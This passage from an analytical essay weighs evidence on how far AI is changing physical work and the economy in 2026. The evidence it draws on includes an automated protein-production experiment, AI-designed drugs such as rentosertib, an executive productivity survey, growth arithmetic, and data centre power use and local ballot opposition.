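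An automated laboratory removes the novice from the process. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5, by then an older model, designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Robots in Ginkgo's laboratory prepared the mixtures and sent back measurements, which the model used to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing the protein had fallen by 40 per cent.

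This weakens the strong version, since the model's decisions led to a cheaper way of making a physical substance. It also shows how far Kevin Kelly's argument about slow experiments applies. The robots could test thousands of mixtures in parallel, but the model had to wait for one round to finish before it could design the next. Kelly is right that experiments take time, but the total delay is small when each round takes days and covers thousands of possibilities. Few questions in medicine can be tested this way, because researchers can't run thousands of versions of a patient in parallel.

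In drug development, AI saves time before human trials but not in the trials themselves. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on it. Insilico says it took 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug and less than 30 months to begin the first trial in people. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) puts the usual time for the stages before human trials at five and a half years, and for the trials and approval at another eight.

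On those figures, AI saved about three years out of thirteen and a half. If the remaining stages take as long as usual, the whole process takes ten and a half years and is about 1.3 times as fast. Instant drug design would reduce it to eight years. This is very close to what the weak-links model predicts and is the best support for the moderate version in medicine.

The first results in patients were encouraging. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested rentosertib in a twelve-week trial of 71 patients. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug works.

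A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib had come further by the end of 2025, when Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in large late-stage trials. Chemists had designed it using machine learning and software that simulates how molecules bind to each other, so whether AI designed it depends on what counts as AI. It would not fully meet the test of being a medicine that people could not have found without AI, because another company had already used conventional methods to discover a pill that acts on the same enzyme.

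deBoer's statement that AI has not cured a disease was fair when he made it, but it could hardly have been otherwise. A drug that a company began to design with AI in 2020 would, at the usual pace, reach patients in the early 2030s. The absence of cures in 2026 therefore does little to distinguish a world in which AI will never cure anything from one in which it will cure a great deal later. Rentosertib at least shows one way in which software could lead to a cure, the kind of mechanism deBoer found missing, though Insilico built its system for chemistry rather than for code.

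### Firms and growth

If AI were transforming the economy, company executives should have noticed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years, although most of the companies were using it.

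This finding fits the digital-only view badly, although it looks like strong support. If AI were transforming only work on screens, banks, insurers and software companies should have reported large effects. The survey suggests instead that the effects on both digital and physical work are delayed while companies work out how to use AI. This supports the moderate version's emphasis on delay, but not its distinction between digital and physical work. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, far less than company leaders in Silicon Valley forecast.

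The survey came out early in 2026, so the three years it covers end before most of the progress described in this section. Executives are also bad at noticing small changes. An executive whose company became 1 per cent more productive because of AI would probably report no effect.

National figures, such as the steady 2 per cent growth that deBoer cites, have the same weakness. Suppose programmers earn 2 per cent of a country's wages, and AI lets half of them write all the software the country needs. That would transform programming but free only 1 per cent of the workforce, measured by pay, for other jobs. If this happened over three years, it would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which economists would struggle to separate from the effects of interest rates, trade or the weather.

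A rise in growth would be equally hard to interpret. Economic output includes the construction of data centres, whether or not anybody finds a profitable use for them. A country that built enough of them could grow faster for a few years even if AI made no other industry more productive. For deBoer's test to work, the higher growth would have to outlast the building boom.

### Data centres

Data centers are a physical effect of AI. In September, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the power capacity of the computing equipment in Colossus 2, the largest site in operation, at 946 megawatts. If that equipment ran at full power all year, it would use as much electricity as nearly 800,000 American homes.

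A defender of the strong version could fairly say that people build data centres with the same cranes and concrete as any other large building, so data centres are no evidence that AI can change how people build. But they do count against the idea that people who avoid screens wouldn't notice a digital revolution. In Hutter's terms, the growth of computing in 2026 was at least partly outward, because it competed with households for power and land.

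Households have begun to resist data centres. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures about them in ten states, by CNBC's count. Most of the measures would restrict construction, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of the votes. Its only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

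A developer turned away by a vote in one town can go to the next, and a few dozen towns are a tiny share of the country. The votes matter more as a sign of what may follow if the buildings keep getting larger. Unlike slow experiments or clumsy robots, they are an obstacle that better AI would not remove unless it also changed what the neighbours thought. Cunningham and colleagues warn that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if its technical progress became self-sustaining.

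Resistance to new data centres would slow the digital side as well. Better software can still spread through existing data centres in days, but the feedback loops through chip technology and chip production require new data centres to house the chips. If towns and states keep refusing them, AI companies will have to get more out of the hardware they already have, or build in countries where local residents have no say over construction.
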